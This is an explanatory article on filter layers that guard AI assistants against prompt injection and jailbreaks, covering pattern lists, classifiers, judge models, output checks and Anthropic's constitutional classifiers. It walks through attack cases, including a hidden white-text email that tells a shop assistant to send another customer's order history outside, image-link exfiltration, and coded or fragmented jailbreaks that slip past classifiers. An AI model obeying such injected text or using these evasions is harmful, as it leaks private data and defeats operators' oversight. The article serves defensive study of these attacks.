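# Filter layers that detect prompt attacks and return a generic denial, and how they fail

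## What is a filter layer, and what does it look for?

A filter layer is software, separate from a language model, that inspects the model's inputs, the results its tools return, or what the model is about to say or do. It uses a guard model, which is a classifier or language model trained to recognise attacks, to decide whether to pass or block each item. In place of a blocked item, it commonly returns a generic denial, which is a fixed message such as "I can't help with that" that gives no reason. Companies put filter layers around chatbots, coding tools and office assistants because the main model sometimes follows instructions in text that it should only read.

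### Instructions and data in one stream

A user's message is only part of the text a model receives. For a shop's customer-service assistant, for example, the developer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions to be polite, follow the refund policy and never give out another customer's details. An employee then types a request, and the assistant may fetch emails, order records or a page from the courier's website to carry it out. The application joins all of this into one long text, and the model generates what comes next.

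*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with memory and tools. Some tools retrieve information, and others act on the outside world, for example by sending an email or running a command. A stranger can therefore cause harm by emailing text that gets the agent to make a payment.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes an intended order of authority in which system instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over any in third-party content. Applications use role tags to mark where the developer's text ends and the user's or a tool's begins, but models do not follow these tags reliably. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to infer, from a model's internal activity, which role it had assigned to a piece of text. When the tag and the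 writing style conflicted, the model assigned the role by style, so it identified text that sounded like a user's as a user's even inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the input separately from the command, so the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He therefore warns that developers may never be able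 to prevent prompt injection completely.

Prompt injection attacks exploit this. In direct prompt injection, the user types the attack instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone else hides them in content that the model will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who has no access to the recruiter's scoring system but submits a CV containing invisible text that tells the system to approve it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content that its safety rules forbid. In each of these attacks, the text that manipulates the model is called the attack string.

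Vendors define prompt injection differently, so two products that both advertise prompt-injection detection can be screening different people's text. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines it as something found in user prompts, and lists jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt as separate types of attack. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for instructions from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. *Input threats*, guidance from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, covers both direct and indirect prompt injection and classifies jailbreaks as direct.

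### Three places for a gate

An application can place a filter layer at three points. An input filter checks the user's message before the model reads it. A tool filter checks what the tools return before the model reads that. An output filter checks the model's response or proposed action before anyone receives it or any tool carries it out. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes checks at all three points and notes that input and output checks are the most common. An application with only those two doesn't check tool results, which is where indirect injections come in.

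According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock's filter layer checks an input against all the configured policies in parallel. If it blocks the input, the application gets a preconfigured message and the service discards the model's work. If the input passes, the layer checks the model's response and either replaces it with a fixed message or returns it unmodified. Bedrock also has milder settings that mask sensitive details and let the rest through, or report what was detected without blocking anything.

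There may be no person waiting for a message at a tool gate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a comparison of fifteen guard models, Liu (2026) describes deployments that either drop flagged tool output or stop the task and ask a human.

### One email at three gates

Suppose the shop's employee asks the assistant to read the morning's complaints and draft replies. One email is about a late parcel. Below the signature, the sender has added a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up another customer's order history and send it to an outside address.

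The input gate correctly passes the employee's request, which is harmless and does not contain the attack. A better guard model at this gate would therefore make no difference.

The tool gate receives the full text of the email, including the white paragraph, because text extraction ignores colour. This is the layer's first chance to catch the attack. But the gate also receives the morning's other complaints, which are full of instructions such as "refund this card", "send the replacement to my office" and "forward this to your manager". OWASP uses support tickets as its example of data that normally contains instructions, and says a detector may need further training to suit such an application.

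If the model obeyed the white paragraph, the output gate receives a proposed email that would send a stranger's order history to an unfamiliar address. This is a compromised response, an output or proposed action showing that an attack has already worked, and the gate can still stop it before anything leaves the shop. If the model ignored the paragraph, the gate receives an ordinary apology about a parcel and should let it through. The model may also warn the employee that the email contains a suspicious instruction and quote it, in which case the output contains the attack string even though the attack failed.

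### What counts as an attack

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detectors that monitor a model's internal signals, counts an attack as successful only when the response materially follows the injected behaviour. Responses that merely quote, describe, translate, warn about or refuse the injection do not count. An output gate that searches for attack strings would wrongly flag all of these responses.

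Attacks are hard to detect because whether a text is an attack depends on its context as well as its words. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That line is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content to report if the user wanted a summary. The sender also matters. An email asking for details of a planned stock-market listing may be routine from a colleague but an attack from an outsider. In the shop, a customer who asks for an order history is entitled to it if it is their own.

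A developer's system prompt can look like an attack, because many attack strings also tell the model what it is and how to behave. AWS therefore has developers tag the user's portion of the prompt so that the filter checks only that portion. If a Bedrock call requires the tags and the developer leaves them out, the service does not filter prompt attacks at all.

Researchers disagree about whether harmless added requests count as attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that released detectors gave attacks and harmless text almost the same scores on the full attack set of BIPIA, a standard benchmark for indirect injection. Many of the "attacks" were requests to recommend a book or translate a response, and a guard model that scores those low is arguably right. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *AgentWatcher*. Their monitor's instructions include a worked example in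 which an added request to name the world's longest river counts as an injection, because the user did not set that task. Both positions are defensible, but a filter's measured accuracy will depend on whether an attack is defined as dangerous text or as any request the user did not make.

More context helps a filter, up to a point. Wang and colleagues give their guard model the user's task and written rules that the operator can change. One possible rule is that instructions in an email from Alice are not an injection if the task is to read that email. This rule would prevent many false alarms in an office, but it would let the attack through in the shop, because the employee asked the assistant to read the email containing the attack.

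OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is more pessimistic about judging inputs. Its example is an email written as a routine follow-up on staff restructuring, which claims that the assistant is authorized to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests with one user request. OpenAI argues that detecting such an email is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the necessary context.

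### Counting the errors

A guard model typically produces a score, and the operator sets a threshold: the layer blocks any item that scores at or above it. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the layer blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it blocks. Say that the shop's tool gate screens 10,000 emails in a month, of which 100 carry an attack. With invented but not outlandish counts, two thresholds might compare like this:

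| Threshold | Attacks blocked (of 100) | Legitimate emails blocked (of 9,900) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 495 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 99 | 60% | 1% |

At the lower threshold, the gate has a false-positive rate of only 5%, but about 85% of the 585 emails it blocks are harmless because harmless emails far outnumber attacks. Raising the threshold avoids wrongly blocking 396 customers but lets 30 more attacks through. Liu compares guard models by their detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate because a deployed gate handles far more benign items than injected ones.

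Those two rates describe the gate alone. The attack success rate describes the whole system, as the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. If ten of 100 attacks get past the gate and the model ignores seven of them, the attack success rate is 3%. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the filter in place, and it can fall much faster than the false-positive rate suggests. Liu counts a task as blocked if the guard model flags any of its tool outputs. If the employee's request involves ten legitimate emails and the gate wrongly blocks each with an independent 5% probability, about 40% of such requests will have at least one email blocked. Even routine text can trigger a false block. In a banking task that Liu replayed, a tool returned a one-line confirmation that the password had been updated, and the guard model PIGuard scored it 1.00.

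Wang and colleagues measured both system-level figures on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no filter, the agent completed 73% of benign tasks and one type of attack succeeded 22% of the time. Adding PromptGuard, an existing guard model, cut attack success to 13% but also cut benign utility to 40%. Their own AgentWatcher cut attack success to 1% and benign utility only to 71%. Most of these attacks failed even with no filter.

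Detection rates depend on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on how the system responded to the last one. Liu used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and therefore treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds. The attacks in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* were adaptive in a limited sense. The attacker edited them in response to the main model's behaviour but never received the detector's scores, so the attacks were hardened against the model but not against the filter.

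### Guard blocks and model refusals

An employee who reads "I can't help with that" may not be able to tell whether it came from the filter layer or the main model. A guard block is a denial from the filter layer. A model refusal is one that the main model writes, so it can vary in wording, include an explanation or help with part of the request. Moving the filter's threshold changes the number of guard blocks but not the model's tendency to refuse. When the filter blocks an input on Bedrock, AWS charges for the filter's evaluation but not for the model's.

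OpenAI says ChatGPT uses both safety training and a separate check. Attackers most often try to make the assistant send private information from a conversation to a third party. In most of the cases the company knows of, the attempt fails because safety training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, a separate check called Safe Url detects when such information is about to be sent. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. A tester who recorded only that an attack had failed could easily mistake the model's refusal for a block by Safe Url, so the logs need to record which component stopped the attack.

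## How does the filter decide that an input is an attack?

The filters that need the least computation compare text with a list of known phrases, and those that need the most have several language models exchange arguments about whether the text is an attack. The amount of computation matters more than in most software because the filter runs on every input, nearly all of them harmless, and the user usually waits while it runs.

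### Word and pattern lists

A pattern list compares the input text with stored phrases or rules and outputs a match or no match. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for customer-support chatbots that look up documents before answering. The software first cleans the text by converting variant characters to standard ones, collapsing extra spaces and decoding common encodings. It then checks for wording typical of attempts to override instructions, give the model a new role or extract the system prompt. Depending on the confidence level of the match, it passes the input with a warning flag, replaces the matching words with a placeholder, or blocks the input and returns a generic refusal. The median check took 2.1 milliseconds.

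A list of rules always gives the same answer for the same input, and an operator can see which rule fired and fix it. But the list misses any attack whose wording no rule covers. It also matches a phrase regardless of why the phrase is there, so an employee who asks for a summary of an article about prompt injection may get a denial. This kind of error is called over-defence, and small classifiers make it too.

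### Small trained classifiers

A small classifier converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a final layer turns those into a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, so it can catch a paraphrased attack that contains none of the phrases in the rules. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned MiniLM, a compact model for representing sentences, and their classifier took a median of 18.4 milliseconds. Sentinel, a classifier with 395 million parameters, takes about 20 milliseconds, according to *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025). The security company Lasso reports under five milliseconds on ordinary processors in its own benchmarks, according to Agent Security Index's product directory, *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*.

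Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier that, at its chosen setting, detected 72% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless inputs. These rates are best treated as approximate, because they report the number of attack samples as both 2,240 and 2,840. Of the 32 test attacks that got through their whole system, which also checked retrieved documents and the output, 12 used new wording that matched no pattern and scored too low on the classifier to be flagged.

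The filter used two thresholds. An input that scored between the two went ahead with its score attached, so that the output filter could check the response more strictly. The filter blocked any input that scored above the higher threshold. Its developers chose the higher threshold to maximise precision, the share of blocked inputs that really are attacks, on validation data in which more than half the inputs were attacks. Attacks are much rarer in a real mailbox, so an operator has to reset the threshold using real traffic.

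Small classifiers can read only a limited length of text at once, so the software has to split a long input into windows. Call the input x and its windows x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The classifier f scores each window separately, and the score of the whole input is the highest of these:

s(x) = max f(xᵢ), over i = 1, …, n

The layer blocks the input when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Suppose that the shop's tool gate splits the email about the late parcel into four windows and uses a threshold of 0.9. The scores are invented:

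| Window | Content | Score f(xᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Greeting and complaint about the parcel | 0.04 |
| x₂ | Order details and a demand to send a replacement to the office | 0.31 |
| x₃ | Signature and the paragraph in white text | 0.94 |
| x₄ | Earlier messages quoted below | 0.07 |

The maximum score is 0.94, so the gate blocks the email. If the gate had used the average, 0.34, it would have let the email through. An attacker could lower the average further by adding harmless text, but that would not lower the maximum.

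Splitting an input into windows has two weaknesses. If a boundary falls in the middle of the white paragraph, the halves might score 0.55 and 0.62, and the email passes. Overlapping windows reduce this risk but require more runs of the classifier. Long documents are also more likely to cause false alarms. If each harmless window has an independent 0.5% chance of reaching the threshold, a harmless email of four windows has a 2% chance of being blocked, and a harmless report of forty windows has an 18% chance. Real windows from one document resemble each other, so the true figure for the report is probably lower, but a threshold tuned on short messages will still block too many long documents.

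Splitting also removes context. A classifier that scores only the third window does not receive the employee's request or any indication that the email came from a customer.

### A language model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text with written instructions about what to block, and returns a verdict. It needs no training examples, and the operator can change the policy by editing the instructions. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* says that a judge can detect subtler injections than filters that match fixed patterns, because it understands natural language.

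LiteLLM is software that developers place between their applications and language models. Its judge scores a request from 0 to 100 on each of several criteria and gives reasons. LiteLLM combines these scores into a weighted average and blocks the request if the result is below a threshold. The calling application then receives an error containing the full verdicts. If the developer passes that error straight to the user, an attacker can read the judge's reasoning, which a generic denial would withhold.

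A model used as a judge is flexible, but slow and expensive. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor* says a judge call takes 200 to 800 milliseconds, and that judging every request roughly doubles the bill for running models, mostly to confirm that ordinary questions are safe. On a local computer, a judge can take several seconds, according to Wu and Maslowski. The blogger zihaoliu reports a small test in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*. Adding NeMo Guardrails, which called a model to check both the input and the output, raised average use from 656 to 1,084 tokens per request.

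LiteLLM can reduce the delay by running the judge and the main model at the same time and discarding the response if the judge rejects the request. The operator still pays for the discarded response. Wu and Maslowski add that this is suitable only if the main application doesn't change anything, such as a database, while it runs. For example, an agent can't take back an email it sent before the judge rejected the request.

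A judge may also pass a text on one run and block it on the next. Developers can reduce this inconsistency by lowering the model's randomness, but its verdict may still be uncertain. zihaoliu found that the judge tended to err on the side of answering "unsafe" in uncertain cases, and that the filter treated those answers as firm verdicts and blocked harmless questions. A numerical score would have preserved some of the uncertainty. The text under review can also mislead the judge, which is one reason attacks still get through.

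In autumn 2026, several companies released decision models, which are meant to do a judge's work at closer to a classifier's price. TypeSafe's Jev came first, followed by products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI (Saha, 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*). A developer sends Jev a description of the situation and a question, and it returns a choice, a score or the probability that the answer is yes, rather than generated text (paddo, 2026, *The Thirty-Cent Judge*). paddo used it to check 9,081 uncertain product matches in 13 minutes for 32 cents. That task was unrelated to attacks, but it shows how cheap a check on every tool call could be.

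paddo notes that TypeSafe's launch tests measured how often Jev agreed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, so a model that copied their mistakes would have scored perfectly. TypeSafe had also published no calibration curve, which would show whether, for example, 80% of the items given a probability of 0.8 are positive. Saha warns that many developers leave the threshold at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. In *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, Karo and ToxSec (2026) recommend using Jev as a cheap sensor for suspicious tool calls, but not to grant permission, because it can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

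*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat made the comparison and sells guardrail software, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Several models arguing before a judge

A judge looking for an attack may decide too early that it has found one. Wu and Maslowski noticed that their single judge often assumed an answer in its opening sentences and then argued for it. Their system, CourtGuard, has one model argue that the text is an injection while another argues that it is harmless. A third model reads both arguments and decides.

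The CourtGuard paper compares its system with a single judge, using three small models that can run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public prompt-injection contest. The harmless texts were 330 prompts containing words common in attacks.

| Model | Attacks detected, single judge | Attacks detected, CourtGuard | Harmless prompts passed, single judge | Harmless prompts passed, CourtGuard |
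|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 74% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 60% | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17% | 26% | 99% | 99% |

With Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard blocked fewer harmless prompts but missed many more attacks. Raising a threshold has the same effect without extra computation, so these results don't show that the argument helped the judge tell attacks from harmless text. Testing that would require comparing the two systems at the same false-positive rate. Phi detected more of the contest emails with CourtGuard, but its detection rate on a separate set of jailbreaks fell from 48% to 32%.

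The choice of model mattered more than the courtroom. With the same instructions, a single judge caught 96% of the attacks when it ran on Gemma and 17% when it ran on Phi. Wu and Maslowski had refined those instructions on Gemma, which probably explains part of the gap. An operator who replaces the model behind a judge will therefore probably need to rewrite and retest the judge's instructions.

CourtGuard needs three model calls for each item. The two advocates run in parallel, so the user waits for two calls in a row.

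### Cascades

Most inputs are easy to judge, so a cascade uses a slower, more expensive judge only for the hard ones. A small classifier scores every input. The layer passes inputs that score below a low threshold, blocks those above a high one, and sends the rest to the judge. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, a post on hamel.dev, a blog about evaluating AI products, suggests that slow judges might be feasible in live use if they run only on the borderline minority.

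Suppose the classifier takes 20 milliseconds, the judge takes 500, and one input in ten is uncertain enough to go to the judge. The average wait is 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 70 milliseconds, but the inputs that go to the judge wait 520. If the operator widens the uncertain band, the judge catches more of the classifier's mistakes, but the average wait increases.

The judge can correct the classifier's mistakes only on the inputs it receives. Suppose the classifier blocks 60 of 100 attacks, sends 15 uncertain ones to the judge, and confidently lets 25 through. Even a perfect judge would raise the detection rate only to 75%. A small classifier is most likely to give low scores to attacks with unfamiliar wording, so a cascade can miss the attacks that a judge is best able to catch. Sending the judge a random sample of the low-scoring inputs as well would at least show the operator how many attacks are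 getting through.

### Describing the job instead of the attack

The operator can instead describe what the application is for and have the filter block everything else. The shop's assistant handles orders, deliveries and refunds, so the filter blocks requests to write a poem or discuss a medical problem, even from people who mean no harm. This approach requires the operator to predict every legitimate request rather than every attack.

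Uber uses a filter of this kind, which its engineers describe in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). Each agent has an allowlist of the kinds of request it should handle and a blocklist of what it should reject. A language model writes the first allowlist from the agent's code, tools and system prompt. The filter then runs in shadow mode, where it records decisions without enforcing them, so that the engineers can find legitimate requests missing from the list.

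Pal and colleagues considered four ways to apply the lists. Comparing each request with stored examples was fastest, but someone had to maintain the examples for every agent, and unfamiliar requests caused errors. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new ones. A cascade of stored examples and a language model was accurate but required running two systems. They chose a language model alone, which reads the lists and the request and outputs "allow" or "block".

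The judge had to answer in under 100 milliseconds, which ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic because calls to outside servers took too long. Among the models Uber could run itself, the smallest was the fastest but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99–100% of legitimate requests and had a median response time of 95 milliseconds. It also approved 15% of a general set of attacks. A slower alternative, which took 150 milliseconds, approved only 7% of those attacks but blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

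They later made it much faster. The model writes a single token, so it spends nearly all its time processing input, and about 93% of that input is the same for every request and can be stored in processed form. With these changes, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds on one accelerator chip, excluding network delays, which is about as fast as the small classifiers above. A judge's latency therefore depends heavily on how much it writes, so one that explains its answer will be slower than one that answers in a word.

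To find out what the lists contribute, Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,180 messages to and from simulated office, chat, banking and travel assistants. They kept the model the same and varied only what it received:

| Information given to the model | Attacks blocked | Off-topic messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
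| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised after reviewing errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The allowlist mainly helps by blocking off-topic messages. It helps less against attacks, partly because the general description already caught most of them. The benchmark also favours allowlists, since the researchers labelled its messages using the same allowlist that the filter enforces. Adding a blocklist raised attack detection by about two points but more than doubled the false blocks. Uber's live system nevertheless includes a central blocklist shared by all agents, so that a new attack found against one agent can be blocked everywhere.

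Pal and colleagues report that, in production, their filter has a false-positive rate below 1% and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of the messages it should block. The second figure combines attacks with off-topic questions, so the miss rate for attacks alone could be higher. Human reviewers help keep such estimates accurate by checking the cases where a stronger model's classification differs from the filter's, and a sample of those where the two match.

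The filter also rejects 2.1% of production prompts because they are too long. If most of these are legitimate, the filter rejects more legitimate messages for their length than for their content, and the reported false-positive rate can't include them.

This kind of filter can block messages that aren't attacks. It also judges each message as a whole. When the researchers added an off-topic or malicious request to a legitimate one, the filter blocked 92% of the combined messages. A customer who asks about a parcel and adds an unrelated question may get no answer to either.

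Persona Guardrail would do little to stop the attack in the white paragraph of the shop's email. Uber designed it for malicious users who type their attacks, and it checks only the user's message and the final response. If the model followed the paragraph's instructions and called its email tool, it would send the order history before the output check ran.

### What the deployed services document

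Commercial filter layers combine several of these methods. Their documentation tends to describe what the filters look for and what they return, rather than how the guard model works. Agent Security Index listed 17 such products in November 2026, and five of them had an open-source edition.

**Microsoft Prompt Shields** checks for direct and indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls user prompt attacks and document attacks. It scans user input for both, and can also scan tool responses for document attacks. User prompt attacks include attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations inside a message, role-play and encoded text. Document attacks include commands to steal data, commit fraud or make the system unusable.

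The operator chooses whether each shield blocks attacks or only annotates them. The response has two true-or-false fields, "detected" and "filtered", so an attack in annotate mode appears as detected but not filtered. The separate programming interface in Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* also returns true or false for the user's prompt and for each document. These results don't include a score, so the application has no threshold to adjust. For false positives, Microsoft suggests switching to annotate mode, reviewing which attack types cause them, or exempting trusted sources from document scanning. A block can also alert the operator's security team. In one Microsoft example, a blocked jailbreak attempt raised a medium-severity alert.

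**Amazon Bedrock Guardrails** lets the operator filter words, forbid topics and detect prompt attacks, among other checks. A forbidden topic works like an entry on Uber's blocklist and has the same weakness, since the operator must think of it in advance. When Bedrock blocks something, it returns the operator's preconfigured message.

**Google Cloud Model Armor** screens prompts, responses and agent interactions for prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaks of sensitive data, malicious links and harmful content. Developers can call it as a separate service alongside any company's model. Their application then has to act on the result and supply the message the user sees.

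**Meta's tools** are open source, so developers can run them locally and decide what happens when a tool detects an attack. They include the Prompt Guard classifiers, whose current version is Prompt Guard 2, and LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production. According to Pal and colleagues, LlamaFirewall runs several scanners in sequence. One looks for jailbreaks, another checks whether the agent's written reasoning still matches its task, and a third examines code. The reasoning check can catch attacks that input scanners miss, because it looks for the effect on the agent rather than for suspicious text.

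## How does it recognise a response that has already been compromised?

An output filter checks for the effect of an attack instead of its wording. An attacker could phrase the white paragraph in the shop's email in thousands of ways, but every version that works produces a response that would send a stranger's order history to an outside address. But the operator must decide in advance which outcomes count as bad, and some are much easier to define than others.

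### Marker strings and leaked text

A leak of the system prompt is one of the easiest compromises to recognise. The developer adds a random sequence of characters, called a marker string or canary word, to the system prompt. The string has no reason to appear in any response, so if it does, someone has probably got the model to repeat its instructions.

In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), Gakh and Bahsi tested the marker checks in two open-source filters, Vigil and Rebuff. They built a document assistant on GPT-3.5 and collected 11,000 prompts, in eleven classes, that reliably made it reveal its system prompt. With default settings, Vigil's check detected none of these leaks and Rebuff's detected at most 1% in any class, because the model repeated its instructions but left out the marker. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat the marker's random characters as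 part of the instructions. In Vigil's case, they think this is because the symbols around those characters resemble a code comment. Moving the marker into the middle of the system prompt barely helped.

They then added a line to the system prompt telling the model that the marker was a secret, to include only if someone asked for its instructions. Rebuff's check then caught between 41% and 94% of the leaks, depending on the class. But this fix relies on the model obeying the developer, and the check exists for cases where the model is obeying someone else. The results also come from GPT-3.5, an old model. The same prompts worked only about 2% of the time against GPT-4o, so a current model might treat a marker quite differently.

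Instead of planting a marker, the filter can search each response for passages from the system prompt itself, which requires no cooperation from the model. One method compares short runs of words. If P is the set of five-word sequences in the system prompt and R is the set in the response, then

overlap = |P ∩ R| / |P|

A 200-word system prompt contains 196 five-word sequences. A response that copies two of its twenty-word sentences shares 32 of them, an overlap of 16%. In the shop, that could easily be a false alarm, because the system prompt includes the refund policy, which the assistant is supposed to quote to customers. The developer would have to exempt that passage.

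Both methods rely on the leak being in plain text. If the model translates or encodes its instructions, the response may contain neither the marker nor any of the original word sequences. Gakh and Bahsi expect that a filter would struggle to cover every transformation. They also tested a looser check in Vigil, which measures how similar the response is to the prompt in meaning. An attack is expected to produce an unrelated response, and so a low score. Harmless exchanges scored anywhere from 0 to 1, so no threshold was usable.

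Matching also works for passwords and access keys, because the operator knows exactly which characters must not get out. Customer records are harder, because the filter has to check who is asking as well as what the response contains.

### Links, formats and actions

Other output checks are ordinary software rules. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it passes to a browser, database or command line. If a program expects either "refund" or "no refund", it can reject everything else. If the model writes a database query, the application can refuse any query that deletes a table. That rule also works when the user asks for the deletion and no outsider is involved, a case OWASP's guidance describes.

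Links need to be checked because they can carry data. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a web page contains an injection that makes a summarising tool encode parts of the user's conversation and send them to the attacker's server. An image link can carry the data in its address and send it without a click, because many chat windows fetch images as soon as they display a response. An application can block this route by loading images only from approved sites, even if no filter detects the injection.

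A proposed tool call is easier to check than prose because it names a tool and fills in fields such as a recipient or an amount. The shop could block any email whose recipient differs from the customer on the ticket. Such rules should cover retrieval tools that reach the open internet as well as tools that act on the outside world, because fetching a web page sends the requested address to whoever runs the site and can leak data that way.

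A check that detects an attack also has to be able to stop the call. *Your agent detected the attack and ran it anyway* (Churchill, 2026) describes HarnessRisk, a benchmark that hides attacks in the material for 128 otherwise legitimate agent tasks. Some configurations detected the attack in more than 90% of runs but were still compromised. Across configurations, attacks succeeded between 13% and 81% of the time. The agents still completed at least 75% of their legitimate tasks, so an operator who saw only finished tasks would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

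### Reading the response together with the request

Rules like these cannot determine whether three paragraphs of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic trains classifiers to do this, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write example requests and responses. The researchers then translate and reword these, or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, so the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. One classifier checks the request and another checks the response.

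These classifiers target harmful content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than prompt injection itself, so they would let the shop's stolen order history through. They are still useful evidence about output checks, because Anthropic paid people to attack them and published the results in detail.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field, for a reward of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict to deploy.

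Sharma and colleagues then trained cheaper classifiers with a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both increases are tolerable, but the bounty hunters never attacked this version. They had adapted their attacks as they went, which is a harder test than a fixed set of automated jailbreaks.

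A comparison on prompts from the bounty programme shows how much the output classifier contributed to the prototype. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of what the input classifier had let through. (The 14% is low probably because many participants had watered down the questions to get them past the filter.)

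That output classifier read the response without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could therefore get the model to respond in coded language that looks harmless without the request. The input classifier could miss a harmful request scattered in fragments through harmless text. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another.

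Their replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then the response as the model writes it. The first version cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers built a cascade, and in the final system its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The model has already computed those numbers in order to write the response, so the probe adds almost no work. For each token t it calculates

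z(t) = w · a(t) + b

where a(t) is the model's internal activity at that token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A single odd token could produce a high score and cut off a harmless response, so the researchers average the scores. In training they use the last 16 tokens, and in live use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The 16-token average is about −1.4, so the spike does no damage, whereas a passage that is harmful throughout would keep the average high.

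When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The table compares the systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

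| System | Compute cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is very large. The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks, because successful attacks were so rare. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, and finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight, compared with about nineteen expected at the old rate. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, although the questions and payments also changed over that time.

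Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find one for the final system may therefore partly reflect who attacked it.

How much refusals improved also depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, a fall of almost nine-tenths. Compared with the 0.073% they measured for a first-generation system, the fall is about a third.

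These figures exclude traffic that the classifiers never check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and finding the suspicious exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts.

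### Stopping a response partway

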